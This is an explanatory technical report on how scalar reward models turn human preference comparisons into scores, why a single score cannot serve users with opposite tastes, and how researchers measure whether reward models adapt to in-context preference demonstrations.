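# Scalar reward models and their ability to adapt to in-context preference demonstrations

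## Reward models, preference pairs and demonstrations

A reward model is a model that scores a response to a prompt, as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers use reward models mainly to train language models. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual kind of reward model learns from human comparisons between two responses and returns a single number, or scalar, for each one. Once trained, it gives the same score to a given prompt and response, whoever wrote the prompt. Researchers have recently studied whether a reward model can instead adjust to a particular person or standard from a few example preferences in its input, without further training.

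Much of the field's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. The policy is the system that picks the actions. Here it is the language model, and its action is the response it writes to a prompt, the text a user gives it.

### Why developers train on comparisons

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which is a different goal from helping the person who typed the prompt. Reinforcement learning could train it to help that person if someone could write down a formula for a good answer. This is easy enough for arithmetic, because a program can check the result, but nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone.

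Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) faced the same problem with simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People can recognise a good backflip without being able to program one or steer a many-jointed robot through it. A person could not practically score every attempt, because reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. The researchers therefore trained a second neural network to predict human judgement and used its predictions as the reward. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. Most of the original tasks needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

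They asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some of the tasks, and comparisons were just as useful for training the network. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives another reason for preferring pairs, which is that numerical scores are inconsistent, since one rater's seven out of ten may be another's five. Judging a response also takes less skill than writing one, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls one of the core intuitions for why preference data works so well.

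Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Their procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used some 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts. One ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and one of nine yields 36. A reward model learned to predict which response in each pair the contractors preferred.
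3. The policy answered a further 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores, with a penalty for straying far from the model of the first step.

The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

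The second step uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The labels are relative, and Lambert points out that a pair can be useful even if both responses are right or both are wrong. Contractors often mark how much better one response is, on a scale from "much better" to "about the same", but developers usually reduce this to chosen and rejected before training, which discards the degree of preference. The reward model then learns to give the chosen response the higher score, under an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred to the other.

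*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists uses of reward models outside RLHF, including filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model selects one. Best-of-N sampling is the quickest way to personalize answers, because changing the reward model immediately changes what the user sees, without any change to the language model.

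### Two users and one pair of answers

A reward model trained this way learns the judgement of the people who supplied the labels. In the InstructGPT project, contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen group and 72.4% on the groups used for training. The reward models had therefore learned a standard that largely applied to new labellers too, at least among people hired through the same channels and working from the same instructions.

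Some of the remaining disagreement comes from carelessness, but much of it has sensible causes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators often differ on how much detail they want, how an answer should be laid out, and whether a refusal was appropriate.

Answer length is a convenient running example. Suppose Nadia and Tom both ask why their bread did not rise, and both see the same two answers. The short one gives old yeast or a cold kitchen as the cause and suggests fresh yeast and a warmer spot. The detailed one has four paragraphs on yeast, temperature, salt and kneading, with a test for each. Both answers are correct, but Nadia wants the short one ranked first and Tom wants the detailed one.

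A reward model that receives only the prompt and the response has to rank the pair the same way for Nadia and Tom, so it is wrong for one of them. More data of the same kind does not help. If half the people in the training set resemble Nadia and half resemble Tom, each response in this pair is labeled as preferred half the time, and the best available prediction is a 50% probability for each.

Suppose that last week Nadia and Tom each compared the same pairs of answers, one short and one detailed, to three other questions: how to reset a router, what inflation is, and how to remove a wine stain. Nadia chose the short answer every time, and Tom chose the detailed one. Their records differ only in the labels, so if a model ranks the bread answers differently for the two of them, the labels must be the reason.

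Three choices are weak evidence, because they would also fit if Nadia dislikes bulleted lists, prefers a plainer tone, or wants brevity only on household matters. People are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons three days later with their earlier answers hidden, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. At that rate, if each repeat were independent, Nadia would make the same three choices again only about 31% of the time. The sample is small. Mild preferences were especially unstable, so a strong preference for brevity would probably be more consistent.

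### Learning from examples in the input

The proposal to use Nadia's record without retraining relies on in-context learning, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) documented in GPT-3 in their paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Examples in the model's input change its behaviour, but its weights (the numbers set in training) stay the same, so the new behaviour disappears when the examples are removed. For instance, the researchers gave GPT-3 English words with their French translations, followed by an English word alone, and GPT-3 supplied the missing translation. They typically used between ten and 100 examples, as many as GPT-3's input could hold.

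They left open whether a model in this situation learns a new task or recognises one from its training. The difference matters in practice for reward models, because one that only recognises familiar patterns could follow Nadia's preference for short answers, which many people share, but fail on a standard unlike anything in its training data.

In a reward model, the examples are preference pairs. The input contains Nadia's three pairs with her labels, then the bread question and an answer to score. Both *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) and *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) call each labelled pair a preference demonstration. Hong and colleagues assume that all the demonstrations in one input reflect a single criterion. Under this assumption, the model must infer what Nadia values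 from choices such as the one about the router, then apply it to the bread answer.

"Demonstration" has an older meaning in this literature that is easy to confuse with the new one. Ouyang and colleagues used it for an answer that a contractor wrote for the model to imitate, and in robotics it means an expert's performance of the task. A preference demonstration records only which of two responses somebody preferred. Both may be mediocre, so the preferred one is not necessarily an example to imitate.

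A demonstration also differs from a description, which is a written statement about the user such as "prefers brief answers". A description states the criterion, but it depends on people knowing what they like and being able to put it into words. A demonstration records an actual choice, and the reward model has to infer the reason for it. Some datasets contain both. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) surveyed 1,500 participants about their background and the behaviour they wanted from language models, then had them talk with several models and rate the responses. Each rating is linked to the participant's profile.

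People's stated priorities do not fully match what they reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares participants' stated priorities with the weight that length carried in their ratings. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and these requests added information that the stated priorities had missed. The link held when the analysis used only conversations before the rated one, which gives some support to the idea that past behaviour can guide a reward model. But the study detected requests for shorter answers from only 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%, so it found neither from at least two thirds. For those people, choices between answers may be a better source of information about their preferences.

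### Why one model should serve both users

The simplest alternative is to ignore the disagreement and train on everyone's labels together. How much this loses depends on how far people differ, and estimates of that vary. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked language models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models, and correlated each user's ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04, or almost none, when the rankings used Bradley-Terry coefficients, and 0.43 when they used Elo ratings. Both figures suggest real differences between users, but the size of those differences seems to depend heavily on the method, and rankings built from one person's votes are bound to be noisy.

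Reward models also have room to improve at predicting individual users' preferences. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests this ability, the best existing reward model reached 75.94% accuracy. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports worse results on a related task, predicting human ratings of how well an answer suits a given user. The reward models' predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These models were small, but stronger language models acting as judges, including GPT-5.4, did about as well. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another on the same task, so part of the shortfall comes from inconsistency in the human ratings.

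A second option is to train one reward model for people like Nadia and another for people like Tom. Sun and colleagues object that the developer must then fix the list of groups in advance. A new user who fits none of them needs new data and more training. So does an existing user whose preferences change, as happens when people gain experience or change their goals. Lambert adds in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that preferences drift even during labelling and depend on how the question is framed. Tom may want four paragraphs at his desk but two sentences while baking, and assigning him to a group won't capture that difference.

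Retraining is also slow and expensive, whereas Nadia made her three choices in perhaps a minute. Lambert estimates that a fairly small contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, that the data arrives over six weeks, and that a good part of the early batches is likely to be thrown away.

Ouyang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that developers might build models conditioned on the preferences of particular groups. They warned that somebody would still have to decide whose preferences to use. A reward model that adapts from demonstrations makes it easy to switch between standards, but whoever supplies the demonstrations still makes that decision.

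All these proposals aim at steerability, which is how far a model's preferences follow those specified at the time of use, with its trained parameters unchanged or only temporarily adjusted. The baseline is the static scalar model, which is trained on prompts and responses without demonstrations. A context-trained scalar model keeps the single score and the usual training method, but its training inputs include demonstrations. Variational In-Context Reward Modeling (ICRM), designed by Hong and colleagues, also takes demonstrations as input, but it returns two numbers per response. It uses these numbers to build a probability distribution over how likely the user is to prefer one response to the other. Other designs condense a user's comparisons into a user vector, a short list of numbers that personalises a shared reward model. Fast weights are a small set of parameters that the system temporarily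 rewrites using one user's comparisons. A generative judge is a language model that states in text which response is better, often after written reasoning.

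## How comparisons become a single score

The main limitation of the static scalar model follows from how training turns comparisons into scores. The formula used for this, the Bradley–Terry model, comes from the statistics of tournaments. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. It is still the most common basis for training reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

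### From playing strength to probability

Give each player a positive number for strength, a for player A and b for player B. The Bradley-Terry model takes A's chance of winning to be A's share of the combined strength:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins 75% of the time. In a reward model the players are two responses to the same prompt. A neural network gives each response a score r, which can be any number, positive or negative, and the strength is exp(r). Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

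P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The last expression is the logistic function, written σ, of the margin m = r(A) − r(B). A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Equivalently, the margin is the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)).

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes assumptions under which human choices would follow this curve. Each response has one fixed true value. Each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias added, and picks the response that then looks better. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly. The shape of the distribution matters little here, since a normal distribution gives a similar model. The assumption of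 one true value matters more, because under it the difference between Nadia and Tom counts as random error around a shared standard.

Training looks for the network weights that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, a method known as maximum likelihood. For a single pair this amounts to minimising the loss

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is close to zero when the chosen response has a much higher score and grows when the order is wrong. Developers average it over the whole dataset, usually passing through the data only once to avoid overfitting, as Lambert notes.

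### One pair through the network

Suppose the training set includes Nadia's choice of the short bread answer over the detailed one. The software joins the question to the short answer and splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The layers of a language model turn each token into a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text up to that point. Because the model works from left to right, only the last token's hidden state depends on the entire question and answer, so the reward model uses that one.

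An ordinary language model would use this hidden state to predict the next token. The reward model has a scalar head instead, a linear layer that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models examined in *reward-lens* (2026), the list has 4,096 numbers. Three are enough for an illustration. Let the head's weights be (0.4, 0.2, 0.6), and let the hidden states be (0.5, −1, 2) for the short answer and (0.5, 1, 0) for the detailed one:

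- The short answer scores 0.2 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.2.
- The detailed answer scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.4.

The margin is 0.8, so the model gives Nadia's choice a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the label had come from Tom, the margin would have been −0.8 and the loss 1.17.

The training algorithm uses the gradient of this loss to decide how to change the weights. The gradient's size with respect to the margin is 1 − σ(m), the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. That is 0.31 for Nadia's label, and would have been 0.69 for Tom's. A pair that the model already ranks correctly with a margin of 4 would contribute less than 0.02, so training concentrates on pairs that the model ranks incorrectly or by a small margin.

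To update the head's weights, the algorithm multiplies 0.31 by the difference between the two hidden states, (0, −2, 2), and by a small step size. With a step of 0.1, the weights become roughly (0.4, 0.14, 0.66), which raises the margin to 1.05 and the probability to 0.74. The first weight stays the same because the update only changes weights for features that differ between the two answers, and their first numbers were equal. The same signal also passes back through the layers below and changes how the language model represents the text.

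### Only differences count

Adding 10 to both scores makes them 11.2 and 10.4, but the margin is still 0.8, so the probability, loss and gradient don't change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that the constant can even differ between prompts, because the training pairs never compare responses to different prompts.

A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing on its own. The short answer about bread may still be bad, or worse than an answer about routers that scored 0.9. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes this as a main weakness of the design because it leaves developers without a reliable threshold for accepting a response.

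Multiplying the scores by a positive constant, unlike shifting them, changes the probabilities, but it doesn't change the ranking. This makes margins from different models hard to compare. *reward-lens* reports typical margins of 4 to 10 for the Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 for another reward model, ArmoRM. ArmoRM's training multiplies the scores by an adjustable factor, initially 100, before applying the logistic function, so its smaller margins don't show that it is less certain.

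### When the fit recovers the true probabilities

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the average loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the gaps between the true preference probabilities and the model's. Each gap is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two probabilities match. Minimising the loss therefore recovers the true probabilities for the kinds of pairs in the data, as long as some set of scores can reproduce those probabilities.

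That condition implies that odds multiply, which can be tested. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. Circular preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors, break this rule. When the rule fails, training settles on the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true probabilities, as measured by the same KL divergence.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a training run that finds the best possible weights. In a real reward model's training set, a response usually appears in only one comparison. Chatbot Arena, which compares whole language models, has far more data per item. Sun, Shen and Ton count more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or over 26,000 for each model. No method could estimate a separate score for each response from a single comparison, so the reward model depends on similar texts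 having similar hidden states and hence similar scores. Sun, Shen and Ton show that this can work. Under assumptions about how smoothly the true reward varies, a neural network's score differences converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The guarantee is weakest for lopsided pairs, where the true probability that one response is preferred is close to 0 or 1.

Even a reward model that fits the data perfectly may mispredict Nadia's preferences, because when many people supply the labels, the "true" probability is the share of those people who prefer one response to the other.

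### Averaging over people who disagree

Suppose 70% of labellers prefer the short bread answer and 30% prefer the detailed one. The average loss for this pair is

−0.7 ln σ(m) − 0.3 ln σ(−m)

Its slope with respect to m is σ(m) − 0.7, so the minimum lies where σ(m) = 0.7, at a margin of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. At that point, each user in the 70% group contributes a gradient of size 0.3 that raises the margin, each user in the 30% group contributes one of size 0.7 that lowers it, and the two totals cancel. The model has learned the population's split exactly, but it ranks the short answer first for everyone and is wrong for three users in ten. With two equal and opposed groups, the margin is ln 1 = 0, which gives the 50% prediction described earlier.

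In general, if W out of d comparisons favour one response, the best-fitting margin is ln(W / (d − W)). *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) uses this rule in one of its algorithms. When all the labels agree, the formula gives infinity, so training on unanimous pairs keeps widening the margin for as long as it runs. This is a source of over-optimisation that ICRM's extra loss term is meant to limit.

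A margin of 0.85 could also come from a population in which every person chooses the short answer 70% of the time. The pooled labels look the same in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise labels alone cannot reveal hidden types of annotator.

Pooling also loses the strength of people's preferences. Suppose 70% of users mildly prefer the short answer, with a personal margin of 1, and 30% strongly prefer the detailed one, with a margin of −3. The first group picks the short answer 73% of the time and the second group 5%, or 53% overall, so the fitted model ranks the short answer first. But the average margin is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which favours the detailed answer. Earlier work cited by Aiyer and Shao showed that adding more users, however many, cannot fix this if each supplies only one comparison. Aiyer and Shao prove that a modest number of repeated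 comparisons from the same user on the same task can.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input. In its hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and little use for information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who needed the grant.

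They also worked out what the average does when there are more than two responses. The fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative. The result assumes unlimited data and a score that can vary freely for each response. Add a medium-length bread answer to the other two, and suppose labellers compare all three pairs equally often:

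- 60% of users rank them short, medium, detailed.
- 40% of users rank them medium, detailed, short.

The short answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, for a Borda count of 0.6. The medium answer beats the short one 40% of the time and the detailed one always, for a count of 0.7, so it comes first. The odds here do not multiply across pairs, and the fit gives the medium answer about a 58% chance of beating the short one, although only 40% of users prefer it. If the detailed answer were not in the dataset, the short one would have come first.

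*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a rule that favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones and is usually criticised for blandness. Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely ranked the medium answer last, their real favourite would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that annotators can have such an incentive in general.

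### A limit that no training method removes

The errors described so far come from fitting Bradley-Terry scores to pooled labels. A simpler argument applies to every static scalar model, regardless of training method.

Let the model be any function r(x, y) of a prompt x and a response y. It ranks y₁ above y₂ when r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) is positive. This difference does not depend on the user, so the ranking is the same for Nadia and Tom, however much they disagree.

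Now take a test set and swap the chosen and rejected labels in every pair. The model counts as correct on a pair when the chosen response has the higher score. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of each margin while the scores stay the same, so every correct prediction becomes an error and every error becomes correct. Leaving ties aside,

accuracy on reversed labels = 1 − accuracy on the original labels

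A static scalar model with 80% accuracy gets 20% on the reversed set, and the average of the two is 50% whatever the model's original accuracy. More generally, if a share p of users prefers one response in a pair, a static scalar model can be right about that pair for at most the larger of p and 1 − p of users.

The proof applies only when the inputs are identical. If Nadia adds "keep it short" to her question, or if the input includes her past choices, the scores may change. The proof then no longer rules out different rankings for Nadia and Tom, but a model may still not produce them.

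### Why developers keep the design

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that producing a single score for a response takes about as much compute as generating one token, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning may need to generate hundreds. Scoring also requires fewer evaluations, since choosing the best of 16 responses takes 16 scores, while comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons.

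Reinforcement learning can use the scores as they are. In the standard formulation given by Halpern and colleagues, training maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. A setting β controls how hard the scores pull against that penalty, and the ideal solution is

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

A constant added to every score for a prompt cancels here too, so the missing zero point does no harm, but the size of the margin matters. In the 70/30 pair, the margin is 0.85. If a policy starts out equally likely to give either answer, with β = 1 it ends up giving the short answer 70% of the time, which matches the population. With β = 5 it gives the short answer 98.6% of the time, so the detailed answer nearly disappears even though 30% of users wanted it.

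There is good evidence that the approach works when one standard is enough. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used their best reward model to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers, which also became about 27% longer, so the gain may partly reflect that model's biases.

### Comparisons against ratings

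A developer can instead train a scalar model by regression, teaching it to predict the rating that an annotator gave each response. Earlier tests of the two methods used different data, so nobody could tell whether the method or the data made the difference. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators rated each of two responses on five-point scales, then marked the one they preferred as slightly better, better or much better. The final training set had 6,766 pairs. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct each way and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known labels.

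| Training method | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression on five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, strength subtracted from the margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then Bradley-Terry with loss multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

The best version of each method performed about equally well, at 93.0% and 92.7%. Bradley-Terry training improved when it used information about how much better the chosen response was, which the ordinary loss discards. Multiplying the loss by the preference strength (1, 2 or 3) has roughly the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. Combining the two methods helped further, and extrapolating the weight changes from the second stage raised the score to 94.1%, the highest of more than 140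 models on the leaderboard in October 2024. A practical advantage of regression is that its scores keep the meaning of the rating scale, whereas the best Bradley-Terry model gave RewardBench responses scores between −33.5 and 2.7.

None of this applies to Nadia and Tom, because the researchers removed much of the disagreement before training. For each pair, they kept only the three most similar judgements. They dropped about 10% of tasks because even those three differed too much, and they excluded the 22% of samples whose average was zero. A standard measure of agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88. This filtering makes sense for learning a shared standard, but it discards the cases where a personal standard would matter most.

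### Nineteen scores instead of one

A reward model can predict several scores instead of one to help show the reasons for a preference. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, whose head returns 19 scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small second network, the gate, turns the prompt's hidden state into 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the final score is the weighted sum. Safety can therefore count for more for a prompt that could lead to a dangerous answer than for an algebra question.

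The researchers started from an existing 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model and left its main network unchanged. They fitted the 19 outputs to ratings by regression and trained the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The resulting model reached 89.0% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the original model.

The weights depend only on the prompt. Nadia and Tom typed the same question, so ArmoRM weighs the 19 qualities identically for both and ranks the answers identically too. Its score is still a function of prompt and response, so the proof above applies in full. One design choice even works against adapting to these two users. Scores for most of the 19 qualities rose with length, so the researchers subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each to bring its correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset. That corrects a bias towards long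 answers for the average user, but Tom wants long answers and Nadia wants short ones.

Someone could replace the gate's output with weights chosen for one person. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses models of this kind, which take a list of criteria and their weights as part of the input. The paper considers the approach suitable for tasks with clear rules, such as checking the syntax of a database query, but poorly suited to open conversation, where nobody can list the relevant criteria in advance. No choice of weights can represent a taste that depends on criteria missing from the list. Even when the list covers a user's taste, somebody still has to find the weights, and Nadia has supplied only three choices. User-vector methods are designed to infer user-specific numbers from choices like hers.

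## How steerability is measured

One way to test whether a model responds to Nadia's three choices is to swap the labels on the router, inflation and wine-stain pairs. This turns her record into Tom's, and a steerable model should then rank the detailed bread answer first. Most measures of steerability build on this idea. Their scores are hard to interpret without the score a model would get if it ignored its demonstrations, which papers seldom report.

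Two imaginary models are useful for comparison. One ignores its demonstrations, and the other always follows the preference that most of its demonstrations express. The scores below for imaginary models were calculated for this report from the published formulas, not taken from the papers.

### Why ordinary accuracy can mislead

Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applies it to about 1,300 prompts, each with a good answer and a faulty one. The fault may be a false statement, a wrong result in mathematics or code, or a misjudged refusal. Most people share these preferences, and ordinary reward model training already teaches them.

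If the demonstrations express the same preferences, a gain in accuracy could mean that the model inferred the criterion from the labels or that the demonstrations helped in another way, such as by showing what subjects and formats to expect. In tests by Hong and colleagues, ICRM's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64, but a static scalar model scored 70.2% without any demonstrations.

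Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, shows how large the second effect can be. He tested language models on text classification, giving them either correctly labelled examples or examples with every label swapped. On a task of deciding whether two questions meant the same thing, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 40.6% right without examples, 78.4% with eight correct ones, and 71.6% with eight swapped ones. About 31 of the 38 points gained therefore did not depend on correct labels. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) cites a similar finding from 2022, that random labels barely hurt in-context learning.

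A test can avoid the problem by using pairs on which users disagree. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* uses synthetic data in which the better response depends on the user's preferences. In the UF-P-2 dataset, one simulated user always prefers the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained a small static scalar model on UF-P-2 and got 49.9% accuracy, as expected if the two users want opposite things. The same kind of model reached 58.4% on UF-P-4, which has four users, presumably because they often agree. An accuracy of 60% would therefore be a gain of about ten points over the static model on UF-P-2 but less than two on UF-P-4.

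### Accuracy under reversed labels

Another remedy is to run the same test twice, once with the original preference labels and once with the labels swapped. Hong and colleagues do this on two datasets of preferences about safe, helpful and honest answers. They swap the labels in both the demonstrations and the test pairs, so in the reversed run the model is correct when it prefers the response that people originally rejected.

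A model's reversed accuracy is 1 minus its standard accuracy if it ignores its demonstrations, as shown earlier for static scalar models, or if it uses their text but not their labels. In each run, all the demonstrations express the same preference, so a model that follows the majority can reach 100% on both standard and reversed accuracy if it can tell which response in a new pair fits the criterion.

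The two accuracies together show how far the labels moved the model:

standard accuracy + reversed accuracy − 1 = net share of pairs on which the prediction followed the labels

The share is net of any pairs on which the prediction moved the wrong way. With 80% standard accuracy and 60% reversed accuracy, the share is 40%. The reversed figure is better than it looks, because a model that ignored the labels would have scored only 20%.

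The same arithmetic changes the reading of another of Krishna Kumar's results. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged whether film reviews were positive, it was right 92.5% of the time after eight correct examples. After eight examples with swapped labels, its answers matched the swapped labels 52.6% of the time. If it had ignored the swap, they would have matched 7.5% of the time, so the swapped examples changed its answers on a net 45% of reviews. He concludes that models of this size cannot learn the reversed meaning, and 52.6% is close to guessing, but the examples did disrupt the model's original way of labelling reviews.

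His main measure, the semantic override rate, shows why baselines matter. It counts predictions that match both the true label and the swapped label, and he reports that it was exactly zero throughout. With two categories, those labels always differ, so any model would score zero.

Other experiments have had more success with swapped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all its models, some with little more than a billion parameters, could learn such tasks from examples. Still, reversal is an extreme test for a reward model because it requires preferring harmful or dishonest answers. A model that fails it could still adapt to the differing but ordinary preferences of Nadia and Tom.

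### Flip rate

The flip rate follows individual predictions instead of comparing totals. Wang and colleagues start with test pairs that the model ranks correctly, swap labels in the demonstrations, and check whether the prediction changes. The texts of the demonstrations and the test pair stay the same. They may swap some of the labels or all of them, and one test pair can have several valid variants:

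flip rate for one test pair = valid variants that change the prediction / all valid variants

The overall flip rate is the average over all test pairs that the model initially ranked correctly and that have at least one valid variant.

Swapping labels does not always imply a different answer, so Wang and colleagues count a changed record as valid only if at least one simulated user fits it and every user who fits it prefers the opposite response. If a dataset's only users were Nadia and Tom, swapping all three of Nadia's labels would give Tom's record, so the prediction should change. Swapping only the router label would give a record that fits neither of them, so it would be discarded. This rule makes the flip rate easy to interpret, but it requires a complete list of possible users. No such list exists for real people, so we can't be sure what Nadia would say about bread if she had chosen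 differently on routers.

The flip rate is 0% for a model that ignores its demonstrations and 100% for one that always identifies the right user. A model that follows the majority of the labels also reaches 100% when every label changes, but it can fail when only some do. For example, if two users agree on three of the four demonstrations, swapping the fourth label turns one user's record into the other's, but the three unchanged labels can keep the model's prediction the same.

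A model that guesses at random has a flip rate of 50%, because its second guess differs from its first half the time. A moderate flip rate can therefore come from instability as well as from attention to the labels. Reordering the demonstrations without changing their labels would show how many predictions change even when the labels stay the same. Very low flip rates are easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues found an average of 14% for scalar models trained with demonstrations in their input, which means those models mostly kept their answers when the labels changed, rather than answering erratically.

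The flip rate also leaves out every pair the model got wrong at the start, so readers need to consider it alongside accuracy. In the example with 80% standard and 60% reversed accuracy, and with no predictions moving the wrong way, half of the initially correct predictions changed, for a flip rate of 50%. Random guessing would produce the same flip rate, but with only 50% accuracy in both runs.

### Mixture calibration error

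Real demonstrations may point in different directions. Hong and colleagues test this by swapping the labels in a share r of the demonstrations, where r takes the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each r they measure p(r), the share of test pairs on which the model follows the reversed preference. The ideal under this measure is p(r) = r, so 30% reversed demonstrations should produce reversed rankings on 30% of the test pairs. The mixture calibration error is the average gap from that ideal, and a second version takes the root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight:

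mixture calibration error = (1/11) × Σ |p(r) − r|

root-mean-square error = √[(1/11) × Σ (p(r) − r)²]

In the main test, the demonstrations concern the safety of chatbot answers, while the test pairs concern moral dilemmas from *princi/pal*, a game in which players guide the moral growth of a virtual pet. To score well, the model must carry a preference over from one subject to another.

If a model follows the reversed preference on half the pairs regardless of its demonstrations, the eleven gaps are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They add up to 3, so the mean gap is 3/11, or 0.27. Their squares add up to 1.1, so the root-mean-square error is √(1.1/11), or 0.32. These are the lowest errors possible for a model that ignores its demonstrations. A static scalar model with 80% standard accuracy follows the reversed preference on 20% of pairs at every r, so its errors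 are larger.

A majority-following model has p(r) = 0 below one half and p(r) = 1 above it. If it splits evenly at one half, the gaps are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. They add up to 2, and dividing by 11 gives an error of 0.18.

| Imaginary model | Mixture calibration error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores demonstrations, 80% standard accuracy | 0.35 | 0.44 |
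| Ignores demonstrations, 50% standard accuracy | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Follows the majority on every pair | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Follows the majority, but misjudges 20% of pairs | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Matches the share of reversed labels | 0 | 0 |

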